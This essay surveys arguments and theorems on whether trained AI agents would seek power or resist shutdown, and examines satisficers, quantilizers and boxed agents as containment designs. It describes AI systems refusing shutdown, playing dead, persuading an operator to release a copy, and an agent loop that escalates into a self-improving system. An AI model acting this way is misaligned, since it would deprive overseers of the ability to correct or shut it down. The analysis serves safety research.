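Developers reward an AI for behaving as they want, which rules out many goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals under which an agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. Several goals usually meet this condition. For example, in the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they later put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored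 it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that meets a new situation and can choose to shut down. Take any goal that fits its training and makes it accept. Now swap the value of shutdown with the value of some other new state that the agent could visit again and again. The altered goal fits the training equally well, because neither state occurred in training, but it makes the agent refuse. If there are n such states, at least n goals lead to refusal for each one that leads to acceptance. The share of goals that avoid shutdown is then at least

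n / (n + 1)

which is 90 percent when n is 9.

The result holds only if the agent is patient. If it can visit a state only every tenth step, it has to value each step's reward at least about 93 percent as much as the previous step's. The proof also assumes that the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect others repeatedly, and that rewards are never negative. An agent that expected mostly losses could have a good reason to accept shutdown.

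The most doubtful assumptions are about what carries over from training to new situations. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it met in training, and that training picks at random among the goals consistent with that training. A goal picked this way would probably give unfamiliar states arbitrary values, but the agent in CoinRun seems to have kept a simple habit of running to the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar say that later work should examine these assumptions.

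Alexander Turner, who led the work on the original theorem, also came to doubt that such theorems are very informative about trained systems. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward changes a network during training but doesn't necessarily become what the network pursues. Krakovna and Kramar allow the agent to learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, but they still assume that it learns some goal and acts on it optimally. Their theorem would not cover a system that had learned a large collection of habits instead of a goal.

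### How strong the tendency is

Even if goals were random, the pull toward power could be weak. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is slightly more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three actions, the chances are 38, 33 and 29 percent. Expected utility averages an action's good and bad results, so an action with many possible results is less likely to be the agent's top choice. Every action still has a minimum chance of being chosen, which is 25 percent with three actions and halves with each one added.

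Single choices are a poor test, however, because the reason to gather resources or stay switched on is to be better placed for later choices. Gallow finds that, over a series of choices, Sia also tends to preserve its desires and to favour actions that offer more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency toward survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the tendencies Sia does have support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that an agent can be rational without it.

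Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A fortune would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. A drawback can easily outweigh a small gain in power. If going right reduces the value of the outcome for Pac-Man by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of goals for which going right is better falls from 67 to 47 percent. But if going right opened up 100 outcomes instead of two, it would be better for 79 percent of goals, even with the same reduction. The argument from power is therefore much stronger for enormous gains than for small ones.

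Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion with more general mathematics. His agents still maximize expected utility perfectly, but he assumes very little about their goals except that no outcome is favoured in advance. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position also lets the agent improve on every possible result, whatever its goals, a random agent is almost certain to choose it.

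In real choices, each action usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving each of the others at about 8 percent. Neither position is simply more powerful, because which one is better depends on what the agent wants. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, where it can avoid that outcome completely. An agent that wants one outcome and dislikes the rest prefers the second, where it can get that outcome with a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent.

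The difficulty matters less when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every maximizer likes that at least as much as any other position. Tarsney points out that the attraction is continuous, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If AI systems have a realistic chance of such power, most of them would be tempted, unless seeking it had very large downsides or their prospects were already excellent. If they face many rivals of comparable strength, the theorems predict much less about them.

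### What the theorems omit

Thorstad (2026) thinks that even a strong tendency to seek power would leave the argument for catastrophe incomplete. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* distinguishes between power being useful, agents pursuing it, and agents pursuing it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would be useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that a state can seek power without wiping out its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

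The theorem about optimal agents concerns shutdown, while Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to gather resources at others' expense. A machine might refuse shutdown without otherwise harming anyone. Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is as useful to an agent that wants to protect whales as to one with harmful goals.

One of Thorstad's objections is about how to count outcomes. Suppose developers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave, and in each state it does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 20 states and staying in the world offers ten, then by the same counting argument two thirds of goals favour Dreamland. Either developers have a very easy way to keep AI systems harmless, or a sensible agent would see that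 the 20 states are much alike and treat them as one. In the second case, we can't predict what the agent will do about shutdown by counting states either.

A defender can reply that some ways of dividing up outcomes are better than others. Customers pay for results in the world, so training is likely to make an AI care about differences between those results rather than about which sheep it counts. That seems right, but it makes the prediction depend on what training rewards rather than on what most possible goals have in common.

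The random draw has the same problem. Thorstad would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her, and swapping the values he gives the two would make him a robber. But his upbringing made his actual values likely, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to avoid becoming one. In the Pac-Man game, two of the six assignments favour going left. If training made each of those two ten times as likely as each of the other four, Pac-Man would go left 83 percent of the time.

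Thorstad thinks capable systems will learn enough about morality to avoid extreme goals. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the request, but weaker evidence about what it would do as an agent, since Zhou and Ackerman found that the outcomes models claimed to prefer had no detectable effect on how hard they worked.

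### A result with an error bound

The argument for danger applies only to agents that know a good deal about their surroundings. A chess program with no plug or technician in its model of the world, for example, has no reason to guard its plug. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if it often fails.

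They describe an agent by two numbers. The depth n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault. The failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of an optimal agent, so that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Someone who knew only how the agent behaves could work out an estimate of P with an error of at most

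√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to give the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Which way it chooses carries information about which is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices reveal the probabilities. When P is 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Agent with 90% of the best success rate | Agent with 50% | Agent with 10% |
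|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

The theorem implies that an agent that handles very long goals must have an accurate model even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one, and it doesn't require the agent's preferences to be coherent. The continuity premise needs results like this, which specify how far an agent can be from the ideal and how much of the conclusion still holds.

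The bound is weak for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 times, an agent that achieves 90 percent of the best success rate at depth 101 could be wrong about its probability by nearly 0.005, five times the true value, and might not know that the event ever happens. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities. The theorem depends on the agent pursuing a long series of goals, so it fits an AI that runs a company better than one that answers single questions.

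The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything and get from any state to any other. Permanent shutdown violates the second assumption, because nothing the agent does can bring it back. Having a model of the world also doesn't give an agent a motive. The agents in the theorem pursue whatever goals someone gives them, and an accurate model would help them obey an order to shut down as much as it would help them resist one.

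### Relaxing the assumptions

The power-seeking theorems also assume that an agent can compare every outcome it could choose. If it can't compare being shut down with anything it could do while running (a preferential gap), swapping values between outcomes, as the theorems do, doesn't let us predict which it will choose. It may still protect a plan it has already picked, as Wentworth argued about Petersen's mule.

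| Assumption relaxed | What still follows | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Most shuffled goals favour keeping more outcomes open, if the agent can steer to them. An agent that handles long goals has an accurate model of common events. | The direction of the prediction, if the agent doesn't know how to reach the extra outcomes |
| Complete preferences | The agent can avoid sure losses and may protect a plan it has picked. | Predictions about choices between outcomes it can't rank |
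| Freedom from noise | The majority shrinks gradually, from 67 to 63 percent of goals with 20 percent random choices. | Survival through many separate chances to shut down, unless the agent can put a stop to them |
| Random draw of goals | Agents whose particular goals need lasting control still have a reason to seek it. | The figures of two thirds and n / (n + 1), and any claim about what AI systems will do by default |

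## Agents designed to stop short of maximizing

Whether AI development will bring systems close enough to the idealized maximizer to share its dangers, as the proximity premise claims, depends partly on what people choose to build. Researchers have proposed several designs for capable agents that either don't maximize or have little to gain from power. These designs help only while they remain in use, and an agent that can rewrite itself, or a company with competitors, may have reasons to abandon them.

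### Satisficers

Satisficing means looking for a good enough option instead of the best one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions. A house hunter who satisfices might take the first three-bedroom house under $400,000. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that satisficing is more than a way to approximate optimizing with less effort, because reaching the target changes what the agent does next.

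Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers, even though their limited goals seem to require few resources. For example, a satisficer might accept any plan with an expected yield of at least nine paperclips. It could carry out such a plan by first turning itself into a maximizer, which would make at least as many paperclips on average unless others punished it for being one. The satisficer has no reason to reject this option, and may well take it if rewriting itself is easier than working out how to make paperclips.

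Sometimes a satisficer's only acceptable option is to become a maximizer. In an example from the comments on Armstrong's post, a satisficer called Sally goes on a game show with a target of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can refuse and get ten instead. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected winnings are 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, which raises her expected winnings to 9, so she rewrites herself before the toss. Sally could avoid the rewrite by choosing a complete strategy in advance, but in this game the only strategy that meets her target is the one a maximizer would choose.

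Other readers objected to Armstrong's definition of a satisficer. A target for the expected number of paperclips permits absurd gambles, such as a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected yield of ten. Capping the count at nine paperclips rules out that gamble, but the agent then maximizes the capped count and, like Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips, may never stop checking how many it has. One reader suggested a target range that the agent can overshoot, such as 8 to 11 paperclips. This gives the agent a reason not to build an unlimited paperclip maker, though it might still gather resources to protect the paperclips it has.

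A satisficer stops searching only if it can reach its target. The agent in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* scores each option by multiplying its share of past trials by the amount its average result exceeds the target. Suppose option A has had 80 percent of the trials and averages 0.6, while option B has had 20 percent and averages 0.4. With a target of 0.5, A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores −0.02, so the agent stays with A. With a target of 0.9, A scores −0.24 and B scores −0.10, so the agent switches to B, then switches back once it has tried B often enough, and never settles on either. A company that kept raising the target to satisfy its customers could therefore keep a satisficer searching indefinitely.

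*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a method that lets users specify acceptable ranges for several quantities at once. Someone might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. If the request is feasible, the agent will find a policy whose expected totals fall within those ranges. Many policies usually qualify, so designers can make the agent prefer cautious ones. This partly answers Armstrong, because the agent now uses a safety rule to choose between acceptable plans. But the method needs an accurate model of a finite environment, and its guarantee covers only averages. An even chance of 20 pieces of fruit or none also averages ten, so the safety rule would have to exclude such gambles.

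### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another way to choose among good actions in a paper presented in 2016. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q. If p(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability

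P(a) = p(a) / q if a is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as the trusted distribution is, so its expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large. Suppose q is 0.01 and people have a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous. In the worst case, every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 percent, and the quantilizer takes one of them with probability 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. A maximizer would take a disastrous action every time if that action ranked highest.

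This limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are disastrous. They only need to know that such actions are rare in the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives some reason to expect this, because people who write a goal for an AI may forget many failures but should remember to cover the mistakes they often make themselves. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that guarantee such a limit.

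The quantilizer gives up some performance for this safety. The table assumes that the scores of actions in the trusted distribution are normally distributed and that people have a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

| Best fraction used | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
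| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in a million | 4.9 | Certain |

The limit applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones. If people would propose a particular cancer cure only once in a million attempts, a 1 percent quantilizer would propose it at most once in 10,000. To get an even chance of the cure, designers would need to set q at two in a million, which could also give an even chance of the disaster. The quantilizer offers no protection if ordinary actions are risky enough. If human traders have a 1 percent chance of crashing a market, a 1 percent quantilizer might crash it every time.

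The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer acts many times. If each decision carries a separate risk of at most one in 10,000, the total risk over 1,000 decisions could be as high as 10 percent. The risk can be far higher if harm comes from a combination of actions. For example, a disaster might require three steps, each of which people would take 1 percent of the time. People would take all three only once in a million times, but a quantilizer that chose each step separately from the top 1 percent of actions would take all three every time if they ranked highest.

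Designers can restore the guarantee by making the quantilizer choose whole plans instead of single steps, but the best 1 percent of long plans are not much better than average. If a plan has 1,000 steps whose scores vary independently, plans in the top 1 percent score on average only 0.08 standard deviations above the mean per step. Choosing each step separately from its own top 1 percent would give an average of 2.7. Long projects, such as running a company, therefore have either the weakest guarantee or the greatest loss of performance, and they are also where power would be most useful.

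### Where the trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of how designers could obtain a trusted distribution and estimate its expected cost. An obvious source is a model trained to imitate people. Language model developers already do something similar when they penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, which is mostly an imitation of human writing.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with relying on imitation. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator lacks data on what people would do, so a careful one must assign some probability to behaviour that people would never choose, especially if a short program can describe that behaviour. "Imitate people until something new happens, then maximize reward" may be such a program. If it took only 20 more bits to describe than imitating people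 throughout, an ideal imitator would give it a probability of roughly one in a million, however safe the people were. More data about people would reduce the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

The theorem is about Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's part and supplied the teacher's normal behaviour. The researchers limited the agent's KL divergence from that behaviour over the whole conversation to 10 or 20. A 1 percent quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 from its trusted distribution, and a divergence of 10 corresponds to a quantilizer that uses only the best 1 in 22,000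 actions.

With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence counted heavily toward the limit, but staying silent added very little. With a limit of 10, the agent did this less reliably. Another language model preferred the original teacher's behaviour to the agent's in 89 percent of comparisons at the higher limit and 85 percent at the lower one. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way, so the agent was probably close to the imitation of a teacher but much further from real teachers.

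As a remedy, they propose an imitator that considers several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. If three models put the chance of an action at 30 percent, 20 percent and zero, the imitator puts it at zero. The probabilities then usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help the rest of the time. In theory, staying close to this imitator keeps the agent at least as close to the person. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build it, and it would also prevent some actions that are better than anything a person would do.

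### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a variant of AIXI that does maximize, and argued that it would still have no use for power in the outside world. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the same researchers explain the behavior they were trying to avoid. AIXI would probably learn that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If it could take over the world and control that key for the rest of its lifetime, it would do so.

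One proposed design puts the agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. Each session, or episode, has a time limit, and the agent chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are zero.

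The agent might know how to persuade the operator to release a copy of it onto the internet. But the copy could not act outside until the door opened, and by then all the rewards the agent cared about would be fixed. The agent does better by spending the episode earning the operator's approval. So a perfect maximizer need not be dangerous if its goal and surroundings are limited enough. Similarly, a robot that cared mainly about its next movement would ignore a technician about to unplug it.

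The argument needs several assumptions:

- No information leaves the room during an episode, and nobody tampers with the computer.
- The agent's hypotheses include a correct description of the world. This makes the agent impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.
- Hypotheses in which outside events can affect the current episode's reward take more memory than the correct one.

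The assumption about memory deals with the possibility that the agent might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer, and that it could trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the number. If nobody has ever changed a stored reward, the agent's experience fits this suspicion as well as it fits the truth. The designers therefore make the agent favour hypotheses that use little memory during an episode, expecting that tracking the outside world takes extra memory. As modest support, they found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among game-playing programs that performed above the median on a public leaderboard.

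Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a severe enough penalty on memory, the agent will very probably end up using only harmless hypotheses. The proof sets no limit on how long this takes, so the agent could be dangerous while it is still learning. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who helps it explore, and they expect it to do far better.

The agent is useful only for work that fits into one session in a closed room. It could suggest a treatment for a disease but could not run a hospital. It also has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not those answers are right. Its designers don't consider this dangerous, since people can discover a mistake and ask for the best arguments against the next proposal. That is reasonable when the mistake is in a proof, but less so when it is in a design that people have already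 built.

### Pressure to optimize harder

A quantilizer may not remain one, since *Embedded Agency* notes that it has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid this if it would be bizarre for a person to hand its decisions to a maximizer. But programmers run optimizing programs all the time. If one in 1,000 actions in the trusted distribution launched a powerful optimizer, and those actions ranked highest, a 1 percent quantilizer would launch an optimizer 10 percent of the time. The power-seeking theorems of Turner and Tadepalli also cover quantilizers, but they assume a starting distribution in which every option is equally likely. A distribution based on cautious people could lead to different behaviour.

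A safe agent may also become unsafe when its surroundings change. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) proves that, in two cases, agents that don't resist shutdown still won't resist it after a small change in their surroundings. In one case, the agent behaves almost optimally for a known reward. But the paper also describes a natural case in which an arbitrarily small change makes a safe agent unsafe by allowing it to "play dead".

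Competition may be the hardest for designers to resist of the three sources of pressure toward coherence that Grace identified. In the table for quantilizers, a company that moved from the best 1 percent of actions to the best 0.1 percent would raise its average score by about a quarter, but would also raise the highest possible chance of disaster tenfold. The company would keep the profits, but the disaster could harm everyone. A company with a boxed agent would face similar pressure to open the box if its rivals' agents could send emails and sign contracts.

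However, customers also pay for predictability. Someone who uses an AI to book a holiday wants an ordinary trip at a good price, not the cheapest itinerary that any loophole allows. Developers already limit optimization for similar reasons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes limiting how far a model can drift from a trusted starting point as a central remedy for reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores in ways its designers didn't intend. It adds that weaker optimization cannot repair an unreliable reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for finding how hard to optimize a proxy when a model chooses among several answers, so that the true reward is as high as possible.

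Customers will reward a company for stopping optimization where the average result is best, which could be well past the point where rare disasters become a serious risk. Suppose stronger optimization makes each job worth $1 more but adds a one-in-a-billion chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1,000 a job. If the company would go bankrupt after paying out $100 million, its own expected loss is only 10 cents a job, so it gains by optimizing harder. Its customers would probably never see the accident in testing. A law requiring every company able to build such a system to insure against the full damage would remove this advantage.

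## How close to the ideal a system must come

The proximity premise requires only that AI development produce systems close enough to the ideal to share its dangerous behaviour, not that anyone build a perfect maximizer. Critics doubt that useful machines will ever get that close, even if nobody deliberately prevents it.

### Pseudo-agents

Grace describes a spectrum of pseudo-agents, systems that push toward goals without maximizing, from an ordinary thermostat to a thermostat with a mining empire. Weak pseudo-agents, which act even less like maximizers than people do, could still do sophisticated work. In one future she describes, AI systems trade shares, direct traffic and try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. The Walmart system makes strategic plans and forecasts how the business will change. It does not build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because it behaves like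 a person trying to make Walmart profitable, and people in that job don't do that.

Grace thinks humans may not be very far along the spectrum but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. This suggests that danger depends on a system's power as well as its place on the spectrum. A machine that is no more single-minded than a person, but can think a hundred times faster and run as a million copies, could do more harm than a purer maximizer with few resources.

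How close a system must come to the ideal also depends on what a catastrophe would require. Suppose a system passes up 999 of every 1,000 chances to do something disastrous. If it gets 5,000 chances and taking one is enough, disaster is more than 99 percent likely. Now suppose a disaster requires a 50-step plan, and a second system sticks to the plan 90 percent of the time at each step. It will complete the plan only about 0.5 percent of the time. The first system is far more dangerous than the second, even though it is far less like a maximizer.

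Customers want goal-directed AI because it saves them from working out a strategy themselves. A system without goals could do much of the same thinking, but a person would have to decide what to ask it. Weak pseudo-agents also save some of this work, and Grace notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects the market to settle on systems well short of the ideal, though probably closer to it than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Her argument is reassuring only if the systems that satisfy customers are not close enough to the ideal to be dangerous.

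A system that tries to correct itself may not move toward the ideal either. In Grace's example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

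How close a machine's goals are to human values matters too. In Yudkowsky's examples, slightly wrong goals leave out something important, such as the dislike of boredom. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose, a mistake a child might make when drawing from memory. Neural networks trained on photographs of faces almost never make that mistake. If machines learn values as well as they learn faces, a powerful maximizer might be tolerable. But a network could learn what people value without being motivated by it, and the ability to draw faces well is no evidence about motivation.

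### Messiness and abstractions

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated online whether real-world complications make an ideal like the perfect maximizer a worse guide. They focused on consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their predicted results. They agreed that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but disagreed about how much other factors would shape events before such an AI existed.

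Ngo started from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI would advance. Yudkowsky had emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself. By 2021 AI had become far more capable without it, because neural networks kept improving as engineers trained them with enormous amounts of computing power. To Ngo, this showed that even a powerful abstraction becomes messier when applied to the real world.

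Yudkowsky admitted a mistake but described it differently. He said he had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to advance and missed a more boring one. He compared this to worrying, perhaps rightly, about how an app would cope with a million users, when the company actually fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build it. He still expected a sufficiently smart AI to improve itself very rapidly, but said he had never presented self-improvement as the way AI would reach human level.

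Ngo replied that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if its conclusion depends on nothing else making that subject less relevant. He thought the claim that consequentialism leads to extinction depends on this. He argued that someone in 2008 who knew a surprising revolution in AI was coming, but not what it was, should have become less confident that recursive self-improvement was the key to understanding AI risk. Yudkowsky agreed that another revolution was quite possible, but thought it was a mistake to expect one that happened to bring the particular benefits people needed. He put the chance that some unforeseen development would save humanity at less than 10 percent, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

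Yudkowsky and Ngo's general disagreement was about whether people can predict how messiness will shift outcomes. Yudkowsky said that good abstractions still apply to a messy world, "just with some messiness around them", and that people learn very little from pointing to the mess unless they can predict which way it will shift things. Ngo thought they could, because he expected messiness to push away from the abstraction. When physicists idealize a block on a slope, they know both the direction and the size of the error. Ngo offered only a direction, which is not necessarily toward safety. Yudkowsky was himself caught out when AI advanced faster than he had been arguing it would.

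Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about how far a little consequentialism generalizes. Humans evolved to survive on the savanna, yet they went to the Moon. Yudkowsky explained this by arguing that the pattern behind coherent behaviour is simple, so it can carry over to situations that have little in common with the ones that produced it. Ngo thought it carried over only because people can reflect on their own reasoning, or because the situations are similar enough. If Yudkowsky is right, a machine that looks like a weak pseudo-agent on familiar tasks could behave much more like a maximizer on new ones.

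Nate Soares, the moderator, suggested that a lot depended on whether AI systems could think usefully long before they could think dangerously. Researchers could use that time to learn how to give AI the goals they intend.

### What utility theory has predicted

In the same exchange, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and prefer actions likely to get them what they want most. If a regulation stops someone from making money one way, the theory predicts that they will look for another. He compared these predictions to the evolutionary prediction that people will enjoy sex, which is also obvious and is still evidence for evolution.

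Ngo accepted that a theory can gain support from facts people already know. But people tend to overestimate how well an elegant theory fits such facts, and advance predictions protect against this. He also expected a deep theory to be useful in unexpected places, as probability theory was when it produced the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed to him too easy. He would have loved a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions. Without one, he compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks that way, with less confidence than a person with a map.

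Yudkowsky's examples fit pseudo-agents as well as maximizers. A satisficer that wants an income will also look for a way around a regulation, and so will an agent with options it can't rank. The examples support the view that capable agents pursue goals, but they don't show how close those agents come to maximizing.

Yudkowsky made one prediction in advance, that a large network trained until it solved many new problems would tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and to roughly multiply the two when dividing limited resources between conflicting plans. Experiments on language models have since given this prediction mixed support, because models' stated preferences can fit a utility function well without detectably affecting how hard the models work.

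### Whether strong coherence is natural

In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod (2023) goes further than Grace and suggests that general intelligence may not naturally take the form of a maximizer. Strong coherence means that a system's decisions approximately maximize one fixed utility function over states of the world, which the decisions of humans and other animals don't seem to do.

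DragonGod prefers shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner developed. It describes values as influences on decisions, each active in particular contexts and strengthened when it leads to reward. Evolution, for example, selected mammals for reproductive success but produced fear, playfulness, friendship and love. These feelings helped animals reproduce, and animals now care about the objects of the feelings for their own sake. A strong selection process with a single criterion made creatures with many values, none of which is that criterion.

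DragonGod called the post low-confidence speculation and asked defenders for evidence, such as systems that become more coherent with more training or greater size. Later measurements have been mixed, partly because larger models can make fewer errors while their remaining errors become less consistent, as the "hot mess" experiments showed.

One reader who replied to DragonGod suggested that an agent made of many contextual values would still remove conflicts between them. It would become more coherent without wanting to become a maximizer, since that would mean giving up values it already has. This middle position is appealing, and if it is right, the convergence premise is only partly true.

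Another reader pointed out that agents with flexible values can build a maximizer without changing themselves. Humans may be about to do so. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable maximizer, because capable systems come from searches such as evolution and training, which don't produce maximizers. The reader replied that people can always put a mind inside a loop that generates plans and picks the one with the highest score. This would be clumsy at first, but determined engineers could improve it. If so, the proximity premise would be true as long as one group of people or machines tried to build a maximizer and succeeded, however unnatural the result.

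### Optimized plans without an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues that a system can share a maximizer's dangers without resembling one. It tells the story of a language model that only answers questions. The model has no memory between answers and no goals of its own, and it can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. The owner asks for a better way. The model writes a short program that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

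The model has learned to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer. It doesn't want paperclips and isn't trying to become an agent. In the story's mild endings, the owner ignores the program, it crashes, or it places some unwanted orders. In the worst ending, a copy of the model detects that the programs are badly coordinated and writes code to coordinate them. Later copies improve that code until the owner's computers are running a large, self-improving system devoted to paperclips.

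The essay concludes that the danger comes from a model being extremely good at general tasks, which makes dangerous plans available to it. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, the model can recommend calling a different one. If the owner asks only for advice on a factory, the best advice may be to invent self-replicating machines, which somebody could misuse. The essay compares this to how people trying to understand physics and biology also made nuclear and biological weapons possible.

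This changes the proximity premise, because the plan now has to be close to the best available one, while the system that wrote it could be anything, even a lookup table. That answers some of Grace's doubts, since a weak pseudo-agent could write such a plan. But the story assumes that a model trained on ordinary text will give answers far better than anything it was trained on, and according to the essay, nothing ever optimized the model to do so. A model that imitates people would be more likely to give an ordinary answer, such as suggesting a wholesaler.

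People have since run a version of the experiment with today's AI agents, which are largely language models that write commands, run them and read the results in a loop. The loop has made the models much more useful, but so far it has not turned one into the story's runaway system within minutes. The loop is therefore not enough without a more capable model, and the essay gives no estimate of how capable that model would have to be.

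### Amodei's moderate version

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejected the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. The usual argument, as he described it, is that a model trained to achieve many different goals in many environments learns to seek power in general, because gaining power helps in most of them. Amodei thinks this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof. The argument assumes that a model has a single, coherent, narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models inherit many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human writing. Later training mostly selects among these personas, but it can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone.

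Amodei nevertheless defends a more moderate argument for danger, which doesn't require a maximizer. He argues that models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, more so as models learn to complete longer tasks, and some will be destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else.

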